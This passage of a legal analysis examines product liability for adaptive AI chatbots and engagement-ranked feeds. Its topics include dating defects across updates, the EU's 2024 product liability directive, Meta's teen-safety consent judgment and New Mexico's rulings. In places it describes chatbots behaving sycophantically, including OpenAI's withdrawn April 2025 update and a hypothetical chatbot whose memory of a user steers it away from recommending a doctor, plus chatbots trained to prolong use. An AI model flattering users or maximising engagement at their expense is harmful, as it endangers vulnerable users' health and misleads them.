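Dating the defect to the first release, January 10, fits the traditional rule and gives the company one standard to meet. But it would excuse every mistake the company made later. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and shipped the sycophantic update almost a year later, so a court that looked only at the first release would never consider the update, which OpenAI itself withdrew. The company could also claim that nobody knew of the risk in January, even if it had learned of it by April.

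Using the date of the last update solves that problem. But the last update before Dana's injury changed the app's colors, and it would be strange if a new color scheme reset the date for the whole chatbot.

Aviation law offers one way to date a defect in a changing product. A federal statute of 1994 bars most suits against makers of small aircraft once an aircraft is 18 years old, but a new part starts its own 18-year period for accidents it causes. *Caldwell v. Enstrom Helicopter Corp.* (2000) concerned a crash blamed on a flight manual that did not tell pilots that the last two gallons of fuel were unusable. The Ninth Circuit held that the manual was part of the helicopter, so a revised manual could restart the period, but only if the revision had changed or removed the warning at issue.

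By that logic, each challenged part of the chatbot's design would have its own date. A claim about what the software saves would date to January 10, and a claim about the influence of saved notes would date to May 1. The June update would not matter to either claim. Dating the parts separately takes more work, but the company's release records should show the dates.

The third candidate is the date of the harmful interaction. California's standard jury instruction on manufacturing defects asks whether the flaw existed when the product left the defendant's possession, and a chatbot that runs on the company's computers never leaves it. On this view, the company supplied the product again on July 1, and jurors should judge the product as supplied that night.

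The drawback of using the interaction date is that a company needs time to respond to what it learns. If it discovered the danger on June 30, it could hardly have fixed and tested the chatbot by the next evening. That date is also wrong for a model that a user has downloaded, because the developer can no longer change that copy.

For a hosted system, combining the last two dates seems best. Jurors would examine the rules in force on the night of the injury and date each one to the update that introduced it. They could then judge any delay in fixing a known problem as negligence. In a case like Kaley's, where the injury built up over years, the plaintiff's expert would have to say which versions contributed.

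Updates made after the injury can also be evidence that a safer design was possible. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), the Supreme Court of California let jurors in a strict liability case hear that the maker had switched to a stronger metal for a gearbox after the accident. Federal courts generally exclude such evidence when a plaintiff offers it to prove a defect. Plaintiffs in the coordinated ChatGPT cases could therefore probably use OpenAI's later safety improvements to prove a defect, which the Soelberg estate could not do in Judge Seeborg's federal court.

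### Duties after the sale

Section 10 of the Restatement (Third), one of its two main sections on later events, makes a seller liable for failing to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would have done so. The seller must have known, or had reason to know, of a substantial risk. It must also have been able to identify the people at risk, who were probably unaware of it, and to reach them with a warning they could act on. The risk must be great enough to justify the burden of warning.

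Makers of older goods can often defeat a claim that they failed to warn after the sale by showing that they did not know who owned the product by then. A chatbot company has an account for every user, so the condition most open to dispute is whether a dependent user could act on the warning.

Section 11 is much narrower. A seller must recall a product only if a government order under a statute or regulation requires it. A seller that begins a recall without such an order must carry it out with reasonable care. The drafters worried that makers would face enormous costs if they had to recall older models whenever they released a safer one. They also thought legislatures and agencies could judge the need for a recall better than courts could.

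Both reasons are weaker for hosted software. When OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update, it did not have to find or collect anything. No US agency has a recall program for chatbots, so waiting for an agency's order would usually mean no recall. A rollback still has drawbacks, because the old version may have its own faults and some users will have come to rely on the new one. But a jury can weigh these as it weighs the drawbacks of any other precaution.

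California law goes further than section 11. In *Lunghi v. Clark Equipment Co.* (1984), which involved a man killed by a small loader, a California appeals court held that a maker could be negligent for failing to run an adequate retrofit campaign, even if the original design was not defective.

To see how quickly a company should act, suppose that the May 1 update raised serious harms among 1,000 users in crisis from 10 to 25 a year, and that each harm again counts as a $5 million loss.

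*Cost of each day's delay* = (15 / 365) × $5 million ≈ $205,000

If the company learned of the problem on June 1 and restored the old version on July 1, the delay would have cost about $6.2 million in expected harm. A three-day delay for testing would have cost about $600,000, which might be reasonable if a hasty fix could make things worse.

These duties are forms of negligence, so Dana would have to prove what the company knew and that it took too long to act, and she would lose the advantage that *Barker* gives plaintiffs in strict liability cases. When courts hold a maker strictly liable only for a product's condition at sale, a company that changes its product every month has less exposure to strict liability than one that sells ladders, although it has far more power to prevent injuries.

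### Europe's test of control

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extends strict liability for as long as the manufacturer keeps control of the product. It replaces the product liability directive of 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market after December 8, 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the original wording, "after 9 December", which would have left products released on that day outside both directives.

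Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes software in the definition of a product, whether or not the customer pays for it. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose but do not bind courts as its articles do, confirm that software is a product even when people use it through the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system is its manufacturer. European judges will therefore not need to repeat the argument between Judge Kuhl and Judge Gonzalez Rogers.

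A product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. Ordinarily, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it placed the product on the market. Under Article 11, the manufacturer loses that defense if the defect is due to software within its control, including an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. The company therefore could not defend itself against Dana by pointing out that the chatbot was harmless in February.

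Under Article 7, courts must consider both a product's ability to keep learning and the date it left the manufacturer's control. A hosted chatbot has no such date while the company still runs it. A court would presumably judge Dana's chatbot as it was on July 1. According to the recitals, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behavior "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

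Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury is slow to emerge. The injured person's own fault can reduce the award, but a third party's conduct and the company's terms of use cannot.

The directive's recitals disclaim any duty to provide updates, yet a manufacturer can be liable if a missing update made its product unsafe. A company that stops supporting its software may therefore have to pay for injuries that result.

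### What a company could not have known

Manufacturers can also avoid liability through the development-risk defense, by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The defense depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance.

The date also matters for the defense in Article 11, which refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or during the period" when the manufacturer controlled it. A company could read the "or" as a choice and rely on what experts knew at the first release. The relevant recital mentions only the period of control, which supports a stricter reading. Under that reading, a company that releases a chatbot in January and still controls it in July must keep up with research until July. The defense already looks weak for sycophancy caused by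 memory, because researchers such as Jain and colleagues have published measurements of it.

Member states can remove the defense in some circumstances. The law firm Reed Smith's survey of the 27 states, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), reports that Finland will continue to exclude it. Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products, and Hungary limits it for medicines that patients use as instructed.

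### Psychological harm and proof

The directive covers medically recognized damage to psychological health. The recitals describe this as damage that a doctor has certified, that affects the person's general state of health and that could require treatment. Kaley's depression would probably qualify. The small increases in loneliness and emotional dependence in the trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI would not qualify unless they developed into a diagnosable illness. National law determines whether a victim can also recover for pain and suffering.

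A claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier, partly through disclosure. Someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within proportionate limits and with protection for trade secrets. Such access is routine in the United States but new in some European countries. According to the recitals, a company may also have to create documents by compiling what it has, so Dana could ask for a dated list of her saved notes instead of raw database files. EU countries are not applying this uniformly. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, found that Denmark's draft law allowed orders to create documents, while Finland's covered only the way a party presents evidence that already exists.

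Second, courts must presume certain facts unless the company disproves them.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as ordered | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation |
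| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

The last presumption suits adaptive systems best. The recitals list machine learning as a source of difficulty, and the claimant would not have to explain how an AI system works. The presumption's value depends on what "likely" means. In the earlier example, Dana's expert could show only a 45 percent chance that the saved notes had put her in the hospital. If "likely" means more than 50 percent, she would lose in Europe as well, and the presumption would mainly help in countries whose courts normally demand a much higher probability. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that would make the "excessive difficulties" part of the test easier to meet, and judges may have to decide whether the directive permits that.

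The fourth row will be hard to use at first. According to the recitals, courts should decide what harm is typical mainly from similar cases, and not many cases about chatbots exist yet.

By the time Dana sues, the notes from July 1 may also have been overwritten, and the company only has to disclose the evidence it still has. If a law required the chatbot to keep logs and it could not, the court would presume a defect. Otherwise she would depend on national rules about lost evidence.

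### Where the directive leaves doubt about Dana

If Dana lives in Germany, the new rules apply because the chatbot reached the market in January 2027. The company therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that the defect arose after the chatbot's release, though it has other arguments.

The defendant could argue that the reply was information, which the recitals exclude from the definition of a product, along with the content of digital files such as e-books. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper that had mistakenly advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Dana would answer, as American plaintiffs do, that her complaint is about the software that chose the advice.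 Her argument has some support in the recitals, which recognize that software can cause damage "through its execution". No court has yet decided whether a chatbot's reply counts as information or as the execution of software.

The other doubt concerns substantial modification. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. The law then treats the result as a new product, and the recitals apply this to changes that come from "the continuous learning of an AI system".

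It is unclear whether saving notes about one user counts as continuous learning. The model's parameters stay the same, but its behavior toward that user changes, and the rule is about changes in behavior. There was no substantial modification if the company's risk assessment covered the effect of notes on medical replies, but there may have been one if the company never considered that effect.

Whether learning from a user counts as a substantial modification hardly matters in Dana's case, since the company is liable for defective software in its control either way. It matters far more for chatbots released before December 9, 2026, which remain under the 1985 directive. Lawyers disagreed about whether that directive covered software. A new model might count as a new product or a substantial modification, and either would bring the chatbot under the new directive. If learning from one person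 had the same effect, two people using the same old chatbot could fall under different directives, depending on what each had told it. A court would probably avoid that result by looking at changes the company made for everyone.

Under Article 8, the company could not claim that Dana became the chatbot's manufacturer by modifying it. A person who substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer only if the change happened outside the original manufacturer's control and the person then supplied the product to the market or put it into service commercially. Dana meets neither condition, because the company's software saved the notes and only she used the result. Someone who retrains a downloaded model and sells it would meet both.

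### Which countries have adopted it

The directive requires member states to change their laws by December 9, 2026. Reed Smith found in the summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no visible progress. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed the law on October 8 and published it on October 27 (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The Austrian government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4.

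An injured person cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a state that misses the deadline, judges must interpret the existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to sue the state for its delay. Someone in Dana's position would therefore have a clearer claim in Hamburg than in Vienna.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people who sue over careless conduct involving AI by giving them access to evidence and, in some cases, a presumption that the carelessness caused the AI's harmful output. Such claims can cover losses outside product liability, such as discrimination. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and formally did so that October, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati,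 Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026).

Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about reviving AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable as other manufacturers are, but the new product liability directive already treats them as manufacturers. Arba Kokalari of the center-right replied that the EU's AI Act is already a full rulebook, but the act regulates how companies build and sell AI systems and does not give injured people a right to damages.

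### Approving a range of changes in advance

American regulators have a tool for products that will change after release, though it applies only to medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before sale, including software that analyzes medical scans. A manufacturer must normally submit a new application before changing such a device significantly, which is impractical if it retrains the software often. In December 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again, as long as the device keeps its intended use.

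In its 2024 guidance for AI software, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe their planned changes and provide a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining method, the tests and the limits the software must meet. Manufacturers also assess the risks and benefits of the changes, separately and together. They must explain whether the changes will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals or patients, so the agency has already considered adaptation to individuals.

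No agency reviews Dana's chatbot this way, but the company could write a similar plan. The plan might let saved notes change the chatbot's tone and choice of subjects. It would require the chatbot to recommend a doctor in at least 95 percent of test conversations about stopping medication, both with and without notes like Dana's. If an update failed the test, the company would stop using notes in medical conversations within a day.

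The plan would make the defect easier to date. Behavior within the plan's limits would be part of the design the company chose in January. A fall to 60 percent for users with notes like Dana's would depart from a written specification, which a manufacturing-defect claim against a chatbot usually lacks. One bad reply would not establish a defect, because the plan allows for some failures, so the company would avoid the "perfection tax" that Geistfeld describes.

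A plan for approving updates can catch only the problems it tests for, so one with no test for sycophancy would have allowed OpenAI's April 2025 update. Without outside review, companies would also have an incentive to set generous limits.

Under the EU's AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that the provider planned and documented at the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications. If a planned change is defective, the provider remains strictly liable unless the provider can prove that the law required the feature that caused the harm.

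In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval bars most state-law claims about a device's design. A manufacturer might argue that if the FDA also approved its plan for later changes, the bar covers those changes, including ones that adapt the device to a single patient. Most AI devices reach the market through a quicker review, which generally leaves injured patients free to sue.

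## Choosing remedies and claims that need no defective product

Damages compensate one person for a past injury. When a company runs a product on its own computers, a court can also order the company to change how the product behaves toward everyone. Adam Raine's parents have asked for an order that would make ChatGPT automatically end conversations about self-harm. But state governments have obtained the largest orders so far, without proving that any product was defective.

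### What Meta agreed to change

On August 18, 2026, a trial of states' claims against Meta began before Judge Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were suing under their consumer-protection laws, and 29 states under a federal law on collecting data from children under 13, according to The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026). On August 26, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. Texas made a separate deal for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The same day Meta settled with the other states, Gonzalez Rogers entered the main agreement as a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce like its own orders.

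The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (2026) describe the settlement terms, which cover Facebook and Instagram users under 18. The table compares the main terms with Gonzalez Rogers's 2023 rulings on similar complaints in the product liability suits.

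| Term of the consent judgment | Similar product claim in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Two hours a day across both apps, unless a parent lifts the limit | Barred by Section 230 |
| No access from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the block | Barred by Section 230 |
| No notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours | Barred by Section 230 or the First Amendment |
| Better age checks | Allowed |
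| Better tools for parents | Allowed |
| No filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | Allowed |

Meta could still agree to the first three terms. In *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a consent decree may go further than what the court could have ordered after a trial. The terms must still fit the complaint, and the parties argued in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026) that these terms directly address the alleged violations. The judgment is therefore weak support for a plaintiff who wants a jury to impose the same limits on another company.

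The announced terms leave the adaptation rule almost unchanged. Meta must offer teenagers a feed without personal ranking and show them prompts for switching off ranking and autoplay, but the personalized feed remains the default, and no announced term changes how much weight Meta gives to a teenager's pauses, likes or shares.

An independent auditor will have broad access to information at Meta, report regularly and be able to take concerns to the attorneys general. Meta says that most of the terms must stay in place for ten years, although a Massachusetts legislator said five. According to Daily Journal, Gonzalez Rogers worried that teenagers would get around the parental controls, and asked what would happen to those whose parents cannot or will not monitor them. She approved the agreement anyway, saying she would not prolong the litigation "for a tweak".

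About 30 percent of the money is not guaranteed, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. Meta pays that part only if TikTok and YouTube adopt matching restrictions and make matching payments. If other platforms agree to similar terms, Meta's daily limit also falls to one hour and its night block widens to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. That is a real problem, though Meta also has an interest in binding its rivals. Neither TikTok nor YouTube was a party to the case, and Massachusetts still had a suit pending against TikTok in August.

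The states receive the money, and the permitted uses include expanding the national suicide and crisis line, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. A teenager with her own suit against Meta still has to win or settle it.

### Whether a time limit reaches the harm

A two-hour limit would have greatly reduced Kaley's use of Instagram, which once exceeded 16 hours in a day, but would not have affected R.K.C., the Florida plaintiff who dropped his claims. By Meta's count, he averaged about ten minutes a day on its two apps.

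The night block should help many teenagers whatever they watch, because losing sleep is harmful in itself. According to an internal Meta presentation from August 2022, 7.4 percent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week were on it at hours when most people sleep. The figure appears in the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), a ruling in that state's separate case against Meta.

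Time limits do less to reduce harm that comes from what a feed has learned about its user. In an invented example, 1,000 teenagers use a feed, and researchers can score the harm each hour does. Some use it heavily but see ordinary posts. Others, like Ana, use it for an hour a day, but the feed has learned to show them extreme diet videos. The last column assumes a new ranking rule that halves the harm per hour for the second group.

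| Group | Teenagers | Hours a day | Harm per hour | Harm now | With a two-hour limit | With new ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use, ordinary feed | 100 | 4 | 1 | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Moderate use, harmful feed | 100 | 1 | 5 | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 1 | 0.1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | | | 980 | 780 | 730 |

The limit cuts the total by about 20 percent, and the new ranking cuts it by about 26 percent. Using both would cut it by 46 percent because they help different people. Nobody outside Meta knows the real proportions, but an auditor with access to its logs could estimate them.

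Some harms take almost no time. A teenager could meet a "groomer", an adult seeking to exploit children, in her first ten minutes on Instagram. A Meta document from June 2019 reported that 26 percent of the accounts Instagram recommended to groomers belonged to teenagers. The consent judgment deals with this danger quite well, because it makes teenagers' accounts private by default and restricts messages from adults they have not connected with. A fixed rule can protect against a harm that varies by user if it blocks the way the harm reaches them.

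No such route exists for the diet videos, so an order would have to change the ranking itself. In the New Mexico trial, Arvind Narayanan, an expert on recommendation algorithms, testified that Meta could ask users more often what they value, rely less on impulsive reactions and measure value over the long run. An injunction would need to be more exact, because federal rules require it to describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must do. "Rank for well-being" would be too vague, but an auditor could check the code for compliance with "Give no weight to predicted time spent when ranking posts for users under 18." That order also mentions no subject or viewpoint, which would help defend it against a First Amendment challenge. In the Ninth Circuit, Section 230 would probably still stop a court from imposing it after a trial, so it would have to come from a settlement or a statute like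 California's SB 976.

### New Mexico's two trials

New Mexico sued Meta in state court and won twice. In the first trial, which ended on March 24, 2026, a jury considered whether Meta had misled people about the risks of its platforms, in violation of the state's Unfair Practices Act. To count the violations, jurors estimated how many New Mexicans under 18 had used the platform because they were poorly informed about its risks, or would have stayed away if they had known. They settled on 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty for each:

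75,000 × $5,000 = $375 million

Under that instruction, the state did not have to name any of the 75,000 or prove that Instagram had injured them.

In May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid held the second trial without a jury, to decide whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right held by the general public, such as polluting a river or blocking a road. Meta compared itself to a polluting factory to argue that a court may stop the emissions but may not close the factory or make its owner treat unrelated illnesses. On August 6, Biedscheid accepted the comparison and ruled against Meta. He treated the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its output, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as its pollution. He found that the harm spread to the public because it burdened families, schools, hospitals and the police.

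Zachary Ward, the state's expert in health science, estimated that 26 percent of young New Mexicans with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. He relied on a 2023 school survey that recorded mood and social media use at the same time. Ward adjusted for other factors in the survey, but some teenagers may use social media more because they are already unhappy. Meta's experts said that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid thought they had considered too little of the evidence.

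Ward's figure would not be enough for an individual plaintiff. Without other evidence, there would be a 26 percent chance that social media had made a depressed teenager in New Mexico ill, about half the probability she would need to win damages. The figure also covers all social media, and she would be suing only some of the companies. A state can win on the same evidence because a quarter of all cases is a heavy burden on its clinics, whichever patients those are.

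Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state had proposed a fifteen-year plan, but he used a shorter period because a court can address only harm that exists now or is highly probable. He also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month and ordered warnings, hidden like counts and restrictions on AI chatbots, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). These changes apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline. Meta plans to appeal.

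New Mexico's limit is looser than the one in the consent judgment, which does not cover the state. Evidence at trial showed that the heaviest 1 percent of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users spent at least 290 minutes a day on the site. A teenager who spent 290 minutes a day would reach New Mexico's monthly limit of 90 hours on the nineteenth day. Under the consent judgment, the same teenager would have to stop after two hours each day unless a parent intervened.

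Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or personalized recommendations, although he had found that Meta's features for maximizing engagement harm teenagers. He reasoned that restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage, because other platforms use the same features. According to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico court orders Meta to establish $567 million fund*, he also avoided feature-specific orders that might conflict with Section 230 or the First Amendment. The first reason is not very convincing, because a court would not usually let one factory keep polluting until the others had been sued. The second is more serious, since an appeals court might reverse an order about ranking even if it upheld the finding of nuisance.

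### What the existing routes offer an injured person

Dana, the hypothetical user of a companion chatbot, would have to prove different things under each approach that doesn't require a defective product. The last three approaches in the table are mostly proposals.

| Route | What must be proved | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | An unfair or deceptive business practice | Usually the state |
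| Public nuisance | Unreasonable interference with a public right | Usually a government, to repair the harm |
| Negligence | Carelessness that injured this user | The user |
| True strict liability | That the system injured this user | The user |
| No-fault insurance | A listed injury after using the system | The user, often up to a cap |
| Professional duties | A breach of the duty that injured this user | The user |

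Consumer-protection law has also become the states' main tool against chatbots. In 2026, Florida and Texas sued OpenAI, as did a group of eight states on October 14. Fortune (2026) reported in August that New Mexico's attorney general was preparing to sue an AI company over a chatbot to which he said children had become emotionally attached.

These laws suit adaptive systems fairly well, because a state can focus on what the company told the public and what it knew at the time. Suppose a company advertises reliable safeguards while knowing that they weaken in long conversations. The state can argue that the advertisement was misleading without having to establish which version of the model each user had or what its memory contained. The company may reply that the claim was true for nearly everyone. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, has a partial answer,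 which is to judge advertising aimed at a vulnerable group by its effect on a reasonable member of that group.

Reason's *A jury hit Meta with a $375 million verdict* (2026) objects that such cases let officials get around Section 230 and the First Amendment just by persuading a jury that they are attacking product design and not speech. The objection is stronger against the nuisance ruling than against the jury's verdict. The verdict concerned what Meta itself told the public or left out, and Section 230 does not cover a company's statements about its own safety.

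An injured user gains little money from these suits. Dana could sue under California's unfair competition law only if she had lost money or property, and she could usually recover no more than she had paid the company. If the chatbot cost $10 a month, she would have paid $50 over five months, against losses of $1 million. She might benefit more from the evidence that becomes public through them. EPIC notes that the states relied heavily on Meta's internal research, which they obtained through the lawsuit. Once such documents become public at a trial, other plaintiffs can use them to show what the company knew.

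Public nuisance would probably help Dana even less. An individual can recover damages for a public nuisance only by showing a harm different in kind from what the rest of the public suffered. Courts normally accept a physical injury as different, but it is less clear that they would accept depression when widespread depression is the nuisance. A fund like New Mexico's might pay for a clinic that treats her, but she would not have to be a plaintiff to use it.

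Some states also refuse to apply nuisance law to products. Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021 for this reason. In 2024, the Supreme Court of Ohio held that the state's product liability statute bars nuisance claims over the sale of products. To rely on the Ohio ruling, a technology company would have to argue that its app is a product, which social media companies and OpenAI have denied for years.

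Negligence, the basis of Kaley's award, is the only existing route that could compensate Dana for all her losses. It also avoids the need to date the defect. But she would lose if her injury came from a flaw that a careful company could have missed, and the company could still raise Section 230 and the First Amendment as defenses.

### Proposals to replace the defect test

True strict liability would spare Dana from proving a defect or carelessness. Courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, so a company that blasts rock with dynamite pays for the damage even if it took every precaution. Law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed extending the rule to training and deploying advanced AI. But courts ordinarily apply it only to activities that remain highly dangerous despite reasonable care and are not in common use. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so a court would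 probably refuse to extend the rule, and legislators would have to do it.

Dana would still have to prove causation, which may be the hardest part of her case. True strict liability could also discourage useful features. In the earlier example, 10 users in crisis suffered serious harm each year, and memory prevented 20 serious harms among other users. If the chatbot caused all 10 injuries, the company would owe $50 million a year and receive nothing for the 20 people it helped. It could charge more for a feature that users value, but someone who stayed out of the hospital because of the chatbot may never know that it helped. The company might therefore remove memory for everyone, even though it prevents more harm than it causes. The risk-utility test avoids this by counting both the users harmed and the users helped.

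No-fault insurance would pay injured people without a lawsuit over blame. The United States has used such a program for childhood vaccines since the 1980s. A tax on each dose, 75 cents for each disease it prevents, pays for the program. An official table lists injuries and the period in which each must appear. If a listed injury appears within its period, the program presumes the vaccine caused it. The program caps compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000. In Dana's example, paying $5 million for each of the 10 harms would cost $50 per user per year.

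It would be hard to write the table of injuries presumed to come from chatbots. Researchers know that a severe allergic reaction within hours of a vaccination probably came from the vaccine. Psychiatric crises have no comparable sign of their cause, and among hundreds of millions of chatbot users, many will have one for other reasons. The program would either pay for many illnesses that chatbots did not cause or require the individual proof it was supposed to avoid. A flat charge would also give companies no reason to improve their adaptation rules. Regulators could charge safer companies less, but they would need injury data that nobody currently collects. If the program replaced lawsuits entirely, plaintiffs could no longer force companies to reveal their internal experiments.

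Other proposals would treat companies somewhat like doctors or lawyers. Choi expects courts to adopt a professional standard in areas where experts disagree. Under that standard, courts usually look at what competent members of the profession do, which could let AI companies set their own level of care. Dana could lose simply because every company saves notes the same way.

Loyalty, another duty that professionals owe their clients, suits Dana's case better. The law professor Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that collect personal data as "information fiduciaries", who may not use what they learn against the people who confided in them. Dana could then argue that the company used her dislike of doctors to make the chatbot more pleasant and keep her subscribed, at the expense of her health. Jurors would have to consider whose interests the adaptation rule served, and the reward signals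 and internal emails would be direct evidence of that. When users' interests conflict, as when memory helps some and hurts others, a duty of loyalty to each user gives less guidance than the risk-utility test.

The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company's directors also owe loyalty to its shareholders, who profit when users stay longer. A doctor can be loyal to a patient and still earn a living, but a company paid by advertisers earns more the longer its users stay. A legislature could reduce the conflict with a narrower rule, such as a ban on using what people have revealed about their health to prolong their use of the product. Dana would have a strong claim if the company had trained the chatbot to keep people talking, but a weak one if it had only tried to be kind and failed to test the result.
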